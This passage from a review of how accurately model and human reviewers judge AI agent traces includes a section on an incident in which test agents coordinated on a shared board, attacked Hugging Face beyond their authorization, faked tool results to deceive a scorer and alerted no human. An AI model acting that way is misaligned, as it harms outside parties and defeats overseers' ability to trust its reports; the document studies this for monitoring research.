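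The shop could therefore run a program on every trace, have a model read all of them or a large sample, and ask people to check what the model flags. People should also read some unflagged traces because, as Dubois and colleagues point out, a scanner that reports only its detections doesn't show what it missed. They also suggest running several methods on the same traces and reading the ones on which the methods disagree.

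### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to leave each other messages on a shared board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research studied the traces over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers focused on 7 to 13 July and used three sets of material.

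| Material | Amount | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | Over 70,000 | Entries on the main board with the prefix that agents gave their messages |
| First set of traces | About 285 | OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion |
| Second set of traces | 1,196 | A text search for runs that had used the board |

The two sets of traces overlap and together contain about 1,300 runs, with the agents' full written reasoning. The first set came from a search for signs of intrusion, which mostly finds attackers, so reviewers could learn little from it about agents that saw the board but didn't join the attack. The second set includes both groups. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs, but neither set covers agents that never found the board, so the traces can't show what share of all the agents would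 have taken part if they had known about it.

To check whether the collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the run that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their traces accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many traces had gaps, so the traces recorded a little over 90% of it.

Many traces were millions of tokens long, too much for any team to read in six days. The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with sub-agents, and checked selected passages by hand. They estimate that the model calls would have cost $400,000, but OpenAI provided them free. That is around $300 per trace, although the total also covers the messages and repeated analyses. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so even checking their work was difficult.

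Wijk and colleagues found several errors in the analysis agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious change a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

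To study motive, an analysis agent read the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It recorded every reason each agent gave, so the counts add up to more than 100.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
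| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to attack in the test | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and that about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' runs. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect these labels closely. They also consider the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might look for another agent's run in order to learn about the scorer.

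The agents' earlier actions support the conclusion that they mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce what the test expected, but they still wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. So information about the scorer would have helped them more than stolen answers. One further test would have been to tell agents how the scorer worked and count how many still joined, but the investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

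Agents often wrote that what they were doing went beyond their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Wijk and colleagues also scanned all the traces for agents that considered alerting a human. The scan returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Wijk and colleagues did not measure how many cases the scan missed, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is.

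In at least 96 of the traces, agents had also faked some of their own tool results to try to deceive the scorer. Reviewers normally trust tool results more than the agent's commentary. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful fake might leave no sign in the trace.

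## How accurate reviewers are

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is an error that the reviewer passes over, and a false alarm is a sound step or run that the reviewer calls faulty. Two rates describe how often a reviewer avoids them:

- sensitivity = faulty items the reviewer flags / all faulty items
- specificity = sound items the reviewer passes / all sound items

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 refund runs, of which 20 are faulty.

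| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty runs | 18 | 2 |
| 80 sound runs | 8 | 72 |

Sensitivity is 18/20 = 0.90 and specificity is 72/80 = 0.90, so the reviewer is right about 90 of the 100 runs. A reviewer who passed every run would be right about 80 of them, but with a sensitivity of zero. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, separates the two much better: it is 90% for the first reviewer and 50% for the second.

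Researchers who measure how often an agent succeeds usually define these terms the other way round. For them, sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the reviewer accepts, and specificity is the share of failed runs that the reviewer rejects. Accepting a failed run is a false acceptance, which lowers specificity rather than sensitivity.

Accuracy also depends on the reviewer's task. If the goods in order 4471 had been opened, the task could be to judge the whole run (the refund was wrong), name the error (wrong retrieval) or locate it (step 1). Many reviewers can judge the run correctly but fail to locate the error, so a score on one task is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

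### TRAIL

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could name and locate errors at the same time. They collected 148 traces of agents that either answered research questions from GAIA or fixed software bugs from SWE-bench. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the model and tool spans in order. For each error, they recorded its span, type, evidence and severity. Labelling each trace and checking it in four further rounds took almost two hours.

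The annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, though an appendix table gives slightly different totals. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors.

The main score is joint accuracy. Madvil and colleagues, who follow TRAIL's scoring, define it as the share of reported errors that match a label in both location and kind. Localisation accuracy requires only the right span. The original run for order 4471 could work out like this:

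| Label | Reviewer's report | Location | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, wrong retrieval | Step 1, wrong retrieval | Right | Right |
| Step 3, unnecessary call | Step 3, unsupported claim | Right | Wrong |
| Step 4, unsupported claim | Nothing | Not counted | Not counted |
| Step 5, unnecessary call | Nothing | Not counted | Not counted |
| Step 6, missing check | Step 7, missing check | Wrong | Right |

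- localisation accuracy = 2/3
- joint accuracy = 1/3

Neither score counts missed errors. If the reviewer had reported only the error at step 1, both scores would be perfect despite the reviewer missing four of the five errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested. Its joint accuracy was 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces, and the often-quoted figure of 11% is roughly the average of the two. Length was a large part of the difficulty. The average SWE-bench trace had over 600,000 tokens, and three of the models could not accept traces that long. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 11% reflects the performance of older models.

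### Higher scores on TRAIL

Two companies have since reported better results with systems of their own.

| Reviewer | GAIA, location | GAIA, joint | SWE-bench, location | SWE-bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass | 65.7% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

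The second row comes from *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues at FutureAGI, 2025), which changed both the model and the method. Its system rewrites the trace as a numbered outline, plans which spans to examine and then examines them. It also keeps notes from earlier traces and runs on a model that the company fine-tuned. The results don't show which of these changes helped, and the gain on the SWE-bench traces was negligible.

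Madvil and colleagues, at the company Deepchecks, give a cleaner comparison because the last two rows use the same model, GPT-5.4. In the last row, it judges each model call and tool call separately, checking for example whether the reasoning was sound and whether the tool did what it was supposed to do. Further checks look at the whole run for faults that can't be seen in individual calls, such as repetition. A model then translates the findings into TRAIL's categories. With this method, joint accuracy on the SWE-bench traces rose from 1.4% to 63.8%, so using a newer model was not enough without changing the method.

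But the size of the gain partly reflects the scoring. About 39% of the GAIA spans contain a labelled error, so a reviewer who picked spans at random would score about 39% on localisation accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored lower than that when it read whole traces, although it was fairly good at recognising which kinds of error were present. One likely reason is that it had to match each error to a long span identifier, whereas a reviewer who sees one span at a time already knows which span an error is in. On F1 for the kind of error, which does count misses, the gain was much smaller, from 0.434 to 0.547 on GAIA and from 0.504 to 0.698 on SWE-bench. The whole-trace scores also leave out traces that were too long for the model, which were 6% of those from GAIA and 23% of those from SWE-bench.

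Agent GPA, a framework published in 2025, also reports results on TRAIL, but they aren't directly comparable with the others. According to Madvil and colleagues, its developers tuned the prompts on one part of the dataset, tested them on the rest and did not report joint accuracy.

### A single call and an agent reviewer

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model reviewer with an agent reviewer on the same runs. Eight agents each carried out 100 research tasks, from the first idea to a written report. The paper lists 45 failure patterns, and three experts labelled 50 of the 800 runs.

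The model reviewer, Claude Opus 5, read the transcript in a single call. The agent reviewer could also open the code, data files, logs and final report, and run its own code. This access matters for catching failures such as a reported result that the reviewed agent's code never produced.

| Deciding whether each pattern is present | Single call | Agent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |
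| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The agent reviewer missed 19% of the patterns the experts found, about half as many as the single call missed. The published figures also imply that false alarms fell from roughly 9% with the single call to 4% with the agent. Accuracy makes both reviewers look better than they are because only about a quarter of the possible patterns were present in a typical run. A reviewer that never reported anything would be about 76% accurate.

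Fei and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that the reviewer did better because it was an agent. It also had more evidence, a detailed rubric, nine rules based on earlier mistakes, and a program that sent weak reviews back to be redone. Separating these effects would require giving the single call the same files and instructions. The experts had also refined the list of patterns through five rounds of labelling. If the reviewer's rules drew on the same 50 runs, its accuracy on new runs is probably lower.

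### Near misses in long computer tasks

Some failed runs look like complete successes. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, built a test from such cases. Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves doing each task on a computer. Swapping the two recordings produces near misses, where the work is competent but doesn't match the request. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it as requested.

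The benchmark has 523 valid recordings and 850 near misses, with a median of 121 steps. Reviewers had to say whether the whole run satisfied the instruction and, if it didn't, what kind of mistake it contained. The results below count only the first answer and cover the 528 items that three other models often got wrong. Agent reviewers chose which screenshots and actions to inspect, while the others received a fixed version of the whole recording in one call.

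| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Near misses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, agent in Codex | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, single call | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agent in Gemini CLI | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agent in Claude Code | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, agent in OpenCode | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
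| Qwen 3.6 27B, single call | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.3 points, made almost no difference to Gemini's and lowered Qwen's by 7.2 points. An agent reviewer is therefore not always more accurate than a single call to the same model.

Reviewers with similar balanced accuracy can also differ greatly in practice. The single call to Qwen and the Gemini agent have almost the same score, but Qwen accepts 38.5% of the near misses while Gemini accepts 10.3%. Gemini also rejects more of the valid runs, over a third of them. A shop that wants to stop bad refunds would prefer Gemini, and one with few people to check rejected runs might prefer Qwen.

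Lù and colleagues also changed the judge's scaffold while keeping the model, prompt and items the same. GPT-5.5's score differed by 3.7 points between OpenCode and Codex, and Qwen's by 1.2. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Qwen in both scaffolds. For these two models, the choice between the two agent scaffolds affected scores less than the choice between an agent and a single call.

On the easier items, GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 92.6%. But people made all the recordings, and the near misses contain none of the loops, crashes or invented results that agents produce. The scores therefore measure how well judges check details against an instruction, and may not predict how well they would review an agent's ordinary failures.

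### Correcting a success rate

If a shop knows how often its reviewer is wrong, it can try to correct for the mistakes. Let p be the agent's true success rate and q the share of runs that the reviewer accepts. The accepted runs include some successes and some failures:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

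p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the reviewer accepts 70% of an agent's runs and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The estimate then depends heavily on the specificity:

- specificity 0.80: p = (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.70 ≈ 0.71
- specificity 0.60: p = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60

This becomes a problem when the shop replaces its agent. The shop measured a specificity of 0.80 on the old agent, but the new agent writes more convincingly when it fails, so the reviewer rejects only 60% of its failures.

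| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 65% | 60% |
| Runs the reviewer accepts | 65.5% | 70% |
| Estimate corrected with the old agent's error rates | 65% | 71% |

The shop would conclude that the new agent is six points better, when it is five points worse. The reviewer is the same model with the same prompt.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. Writing s for sensitivity and t for specificity:

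error = [p × (s_new − s_old) + (1 − p) × (t_old − t_new)] / (s_old + t_old − 1)

For the new agent, this is (0.40 × 0.20)/0.70 ≈ 0.11, the gap between 71% and 60%. The problem is worse for weak reviewers because the divisor is smaller. If sensitivity plus specificity is only 1.25, the divisor is 0.25, so the correction multiplies any change in the reviewer's errors by four.

### Why accuracy changes between agents

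Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much a reviewer's errors vary. The main test ran 35 versions of a simple coding agent, most using different models, on the same 250 software issues. Three judges read each issue and the agent's proposed fix, but not the trace, and Li compared their verdicts with software test results.

| Judge | Failed fixes accepted, median agent | Lowest and highest agent |
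|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

The judges accepted more failed fixes from better agents, even when Li compared agents that had failed on the same issue. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often a judge accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82 across the judges, and 0.94 in a later test with eight versions of another coding agent. A better agent's failures probably look more like working code. Part of the pattern could also come from the tests, which sometimes reject a correct fix. People have not yet checked the fixes independently.

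The difficulty of the task also affects reviewers' accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. In 1,106 expert-labelled web agent runs from the AgentRewardBench dataset, judges accepted a failed run more often if another agent had solved the same task. On the coding issues, they accepted such runs less often. A team therefore can't predict its reviewer's errors from difficulty alone.

Developers need to know whether a new version is better than the last. Li compared 20 pairs of versions, using each of the three judges separately. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge found a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm, and in 3 it missed one that the tests had found. No judge found a clear improvement where the tests showed a clear decline. The judges mostly erred by overstating improvements. For the change from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, they reported gains of 10 to 16 points, while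 the tests showed a gain of 4 points, which was within the margin of error.

Correcting the scores with the older version's error rates raised the average error in the measured difference in these comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. This fits the formula that Ameur and colleagues derive, since Gemini's sensitivity and specificity add up to only about 1.25 for the median agent. On AgentRewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the error rose from 4.3 points to 6.7.

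A judge may also apply a different standard from the benchmark. In tests with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised one of them for a working habit that did not affect the benchmark's reward. This is a mistake only if the shop doesn't care about the habit.

Ameur and colleagues point to the length of the run as another possible cause. They quote an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, which they did not repeat:

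| Judge | Successes accepted, shortest third of runs | Successes accepted, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

If these figures hold, an agent that works in many small steps would get a much lower score than an equally successful agent that works in a few. Length may not be the cause of the misses, because long runs may also involve harder tasks.

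One response is to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each type of run, but this takes many labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with 48 types of run, the average error was still 7.7 points after 4,800 labels.

### Checking a sample from each agent

A simpler solution is to have people check a random sample of the new agent's own runs. Suppose the reviewer accepts 70% of 10,000 refunds. People check 100 of them at random and accept 60, while the reviewer accepted 70 of the same 100:

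estimate = 0.70 − (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.60

The shop doesn't need to know the reviewer's sensitivity or specificity, and it reuses nothing from the old agent. In the same simulation, a refined version of this method, with people checking 12% of the runs, had an average error of about 2 points. When Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents, the fixed correction never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts, while the estimates based on random checks were almost free of bias. These tests used partly artificial data, so they show that the method works under its assumptions, including that the human labels are right.

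The reviewer's verdicts may add little to such a sample. With the error rates in this example, combining them with the 100 human labels gives a margin of error of about 9.0 points, compared with 9.6 points for the labels alone. Giving the verdicts less weight would help somewhat, but Li found similarly modest gains when comparing two agents. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judges narrowed the margin by 5% on the coding issues and 13% on AgentRewardBench. A model reviewer is still useful for finding individual faults, but it can't replace many of the human labels needed to measure a success rate.

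### How reliable the human labels are

All these scores compare a reviewer with people or software tests, and both make mistakes.

| Labels | Evidence of their reliability |
|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Two experts agreed on 89.3% of 84 runs, with a kappa of 0.78 |
| AutoResearch | Three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round |
| TRAIL | A second check changed 5.3% of the reviewed spans on GAIA and 5.6% on SWE-bench |
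| AgentHorizon | No measure of agreement between independent annotators |

The AutoResearch figure comes from experts who had discussed and refined the definitions four times, so someone who only reads the definitions may agree with the experts less often.

TRAIL's revision rates are weaker evidence of high agreement than Deshpande and colleagues suggest. A person who checks an existing label tends to leave it alone, so the rates don't show whether two people working separately would agree. Most spans also contain no error. The checkers changed about 62 spans, equal to at least 11% of the number labelled as faulty.

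Madvil and colleagues found inconsistencies in the labels. In one trace, an agent made the same malformed call several times, and the annotators sometimes assigned the error to the model call that wrote the request and sometimes to the tool call that failed. A reviewer that followed either rule consistently would lose points. Some categories also overlap, and one span has both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance" as labels for the same behaviour. These inconsistencies affect joint accuracy most, because a reviewer has to match both the annotator's span and category.

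For AgentHorizon, reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings from the valid examples because they could not determine whether the work met its instruction. Excluding doubtful cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than a real review, which includes them.

Label errors limit the score a reviewer can reach. If the two AgentRewardBench experts were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, their 89.3% agreement means each was right about 94% of the time. Measured against one expert's labels, a perfect reviewer would score about 94%, and a reviewer who was actually right 90% of the time would score about 85%. A gap of two or three points between reviewers may therefore arise because one of them shares more of the labels' mistakes.

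If the annotator and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often than either is right, so their agreement will overstate the reviewer's accuracy. But when the annotator misses an error, a reviewer's correct flag is counted as a false alarm. Kartik and colleagues say that AgentCompass found real errors in TRAIL that the annotators had overlooked, and each of these would have lowered its score.

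TRAIL's annotators did not check facts outside the trace, because the models they were testing could not do so either. Given the run for order 4471, the annotators could not have known that the shop had replaced its 2024 policy, and might have labelled the first search as sound. A reviewer who looked up the current policy and flagged that search would be right, but TRAIL's scoring would then count the flag as a mistake.

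## When the reviewer shares the agent's scaffold

Developers often build a reviewer from an agent that already works, giving it the same search index, the same tools, much of the same prompt and sometimes the same model. This saves time, but the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the reviewer tends to miss for the same reason that the agent made it.

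The argument for expecting shared blind spots has three premises:

1. Some of an agent's errors have lasting causes in its prompts, tools, search index, context handling or model, so they recur from run to run.
2. The reviewer uses some of the same parts.
3. The cause that produced the error also hides it from the reviewer.

If all three are true, the reviewer will miss these errors more often than its general test score suggests. Public benchmarks such as TRAIL use agents built on other scaffolds, so a score there mostly measures how well the reviewer catches errors whose causes it doesn't share. Testing the reviewer on the agent's own runs solves this only if the people who label the errors have information the agent lacked.

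*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks that an agent has finished its work, describes the same problem in software. A model with a blind spot writes a program that omits a case, then writes a checker that omits the same case, so the faulty program passes. The paper treats this as an open problem and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### How one cause can hide an error

Suppose the shop adds a reviewer that checks every refund against the policy. The reviewer searches the shop's index, gets the same undated 2024 page as the agent and approves the refund.

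| Reviewer's model | Policy the reviewer reads | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | 2024 page | Approves |
| Different | 2024 page | Approves |
| Same as the agent's | Current policy | Flags the missing inspection |
| Different | Current policy | Flags the missing inspection |

Using a different model as the reviewer makes little difference here because nothing on the page shows that the policy is out of date. A careful model might still ask someone to confirm the policy because it is undated. But even the agent's own model can catch the error once it has the current rule.

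A reviewer can share the agent's evidence without using any of its software. If it only reads the trace, the 2024 page is the only policy it has. Other parts of the scaffold could hide errors in similar ways:

| Shared part | How the agent goes wrong | Why the reviewer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The shop's instructions leave out the inspection rule | It judges the refund by the same instructions |
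| Tool | The order lookup lists every return as "unopened" by default | A second lookup gives the same result |
| Context handling | The scaffold cuts off the end of the policy, where the rule is | It reads the same shortened page |
| Control loop | The run ends before the warehouse reports on the goods | It starts straight away, so it has no report either |
| Model | The model assumes that returned goods are unopened | It makes the same assumption |

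A reviewer affected by the same fault as the agent can sometimes catch part of the resulting error. In the supplier-payment failure described in *TRACE*, a reviewer with the same faulty instruction file would accept the wrong limit, but it could still notice the two later fields showing that the procurement team had to approve the invoice.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a reviewer missed 20% of errors in general tests, and the shop's agent now makes 50 errors. The test result predicts that 10 of them will pass review. But 30 of the errors have causes that the reviewer shares, and it misses 70% of those:

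- errors with shared causes: 30 × 0.70 = 21 missed
- other errors: 20 × 0.20 = 4 missed
- total: 25 missed

The reviewer therefore misses half of the errors, 15 more than the test predicted. In general, if s is the share of errors with shared causes:

miss rate = s × (miss rate on shared causes) + (1 − s) × (miss rate on other errors)

The result depends heavily on s. With the same two miss rates, the number of errors that pass would be:

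| Errors with shared causes | Errors that pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 5 (10%) | 12.5 |
| 15 (30%) | 17.5 |
| 30 (60%) | 25 |

Shared causes also account for a larger proportion of the errors that pass the review (21 of 25, or 84%) than of the errors before it (60%). A second reviewer with the same parts may therefore add little. If it misses the same 21 errors and 20% of the other 4, about 22 errors still get through. A developer who assumed that the two reviewers missed errors independently would expect only 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.

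These figures are invented. To replace them with real ones, the shop would have to find the errors its reviewer missed and work out what caused each one.

### Self-preference and lack of skill

A reviewer can also miss an error because its model is biased towards its own output, or because it isn't good enough at reviewing. These problems need different fixes, and a developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

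| Why the reviewer misses the error | Change only the model | Change only the evidence | Show the run in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index | Little help | Helps if the new source is correct | No help |
| Shared gap in the model | Helps if the new model lacks the gap | May help | Little help |
| Bias towards its own work | Helps | Little help | Helps |
| Lack of skill | Helps if the new model is better | May help | Little help |

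In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated one form of favouritism. They asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of an action, varying only whether the action appeared in the model's own earlier output or in a new request from the user.

Models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own output. In one coding test, this made them five times more likely to approve code influenced by malicious instructions. In a test with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

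The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated itself. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. A developer who tests a reviewer on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own, even if the reviewer and the agent don't share a gap in knowledge.

This bias differs from the problem with the 2024 page because the model has everything it needs to judge the action, and judges it correctly when it is presented differently. The scaffold still matters because it determines whether the review happens in the same conversation. But moving the review to a new conversation wouldn't give the reviewer the shop's current policy.

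Some reviewers miss errors because they don't check carefully. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of teams in which one agent does the work and another verifies it, examined 384 cases where the verifier wrongly accepted the work. Some verifiers approved it without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the working agent's claim that it had finished. Fei and colleagues also list superficial self-review and uncritical acceptance of tool outputs among the failures of research agents. A reviewer with a different model and index could be just as careless, so a missed error alone doesn't show that the reviewer and the agent share a blind spot.

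### Do agents' errors have lasting causes?

There is good evidence that scaffolds cause some failures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models on four scaffolds and compared the results on the same tasks. Kimi K2.7 had these scores on ClawMark, a set of 100 office tasks that unfold over several days:

| Scaffold | Average score out of 100 | Runs that ended normally with a valid result |
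|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3% |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100.0% |
| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99.3% |

The model and tasks were the same in all four rows, and each score is an average over 400 runs, so chance can't explain the gap. Nearly all the runs on the two worst scaffolds ended normally, so a reviewer who checked only for crashes and invalid results would have found almost nothing wrong with them.

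Zhang and colleagues looked for runs in which Kimi announced an action in its reasoning but then produced neither a tool call nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of the runs on Pi, 6.8% of those on Codex and none of those on the other two scaffolds. The affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others on the same scaffold, so this fault explains little of the difference in scores.

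The best scaffold also depends on the model. On a set of 45 software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher with Codex than with OpenCode (36.1 against 32.2), while MiniMax M3 scored much higher with OpenCode (62.8 against 30.6). Some lasting causes of failure therefore lie in the combination of model and scaffold, and a reviewer that shares only the model or only the scaffold might not share them.

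*ProbeAgent* (2026) gives more direct evidence about kinds of failure. It generated 347 test environments and collected 1,244 explained failures. Agents with related models or scaffolds shared more kinds of failure than unrelated agents did. For example, some agents handed a customer over to a person and then skipped the closing actions the task still required. Other failures persisted when the model or scaffold changed, so a reviewer with a different model or scaffold may still share some of the agent's weaknesses.

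Models also make recurring errors as reviewers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether research reports and coding traces met specific requirements. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Voting removes random mistakes but not those a model makes nearly every time.

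All of this supports the premise that some errors recur for lasting reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons also make a reviewer miss the errors.

### Different models can make the same mistakes

Long before language models, software engineers tested a similar idea, hoping that if separate teams wrote the same program, one version would work where another failed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) summarises a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson showed that independently developed versions fail in correlated ways.

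The effect on two reviewers is easy to calculate. If each misses a share p of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 20% of the errors (p = 0.2) and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of the errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, three times as many.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

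| Questions | Models | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when both their companies and architectures differed. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on a right answer that is marked wrong.

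Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In this case, what caused the error also hid it from the judge, as the argument requires. But the judge had no trace or source to check, and a trace reviewer usually has more to go on than its own answer.

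A larger group of models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote over 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but the weaker models in the group may also have pulled it down.

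Agreement among agents can be just as misleading. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a security flaw that a single test showed didn't exist. The agents may have shared assumptions from their training data. Their agreement added little evidence because none of them had run the test.

The study by Peng and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the most accurate reviewers, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding traces. For example, GPT-5.4 was often too strict with coding traces, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A different model would therefore catch many of these errors.

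But two models with a low overlap in errors may still not fail independently. If overlap means the number of errors both models make divided by the number that either makes, then independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding traces, given the models' accuracy. The actual figures are three to four times higher. Changing the model should help with many errors, but less than it would if the models failed independently.

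### Do models miss their own family's errors?

A reviewer that shares the agent's model should find the agent's errors especially hard to catch. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families.

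The main measure is verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is roughly how much the model could improve by retrying until the verifier accepts an answer.

The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger when they checked models from their own family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that answered the questions better accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The argument predicts this pattern when the reviewer and agent share a model.

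Lu and colleagues suggest that some models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by two older families. Asking the same model to check again may find few of the remaining wrong answers, because it already failed to correct them the first time. The tests used single answers without tools, so they don't show how large the effect would be in agent traces.

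The evidence from real traces is mixed. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had models judge individual steps by customer-service and coding agents. Each judge received what the agent had at that point, including its list of tools, and people then checked the errors the judges flagged. Judges did not flag significantly fewer steps by agents from their own model family.

The published counts also allow a rough comparison of how many errors the judges found. The table covers customer-service runs and includes every flag that people considered correctly placed, even if the judge explained the error badly.

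| Judge | Correct flags, GPT-OSS-20B's runs | Correct flags, Qwen3's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 195 | 119 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 130 | 115 |
| Qwen3 | 105 | 77 |

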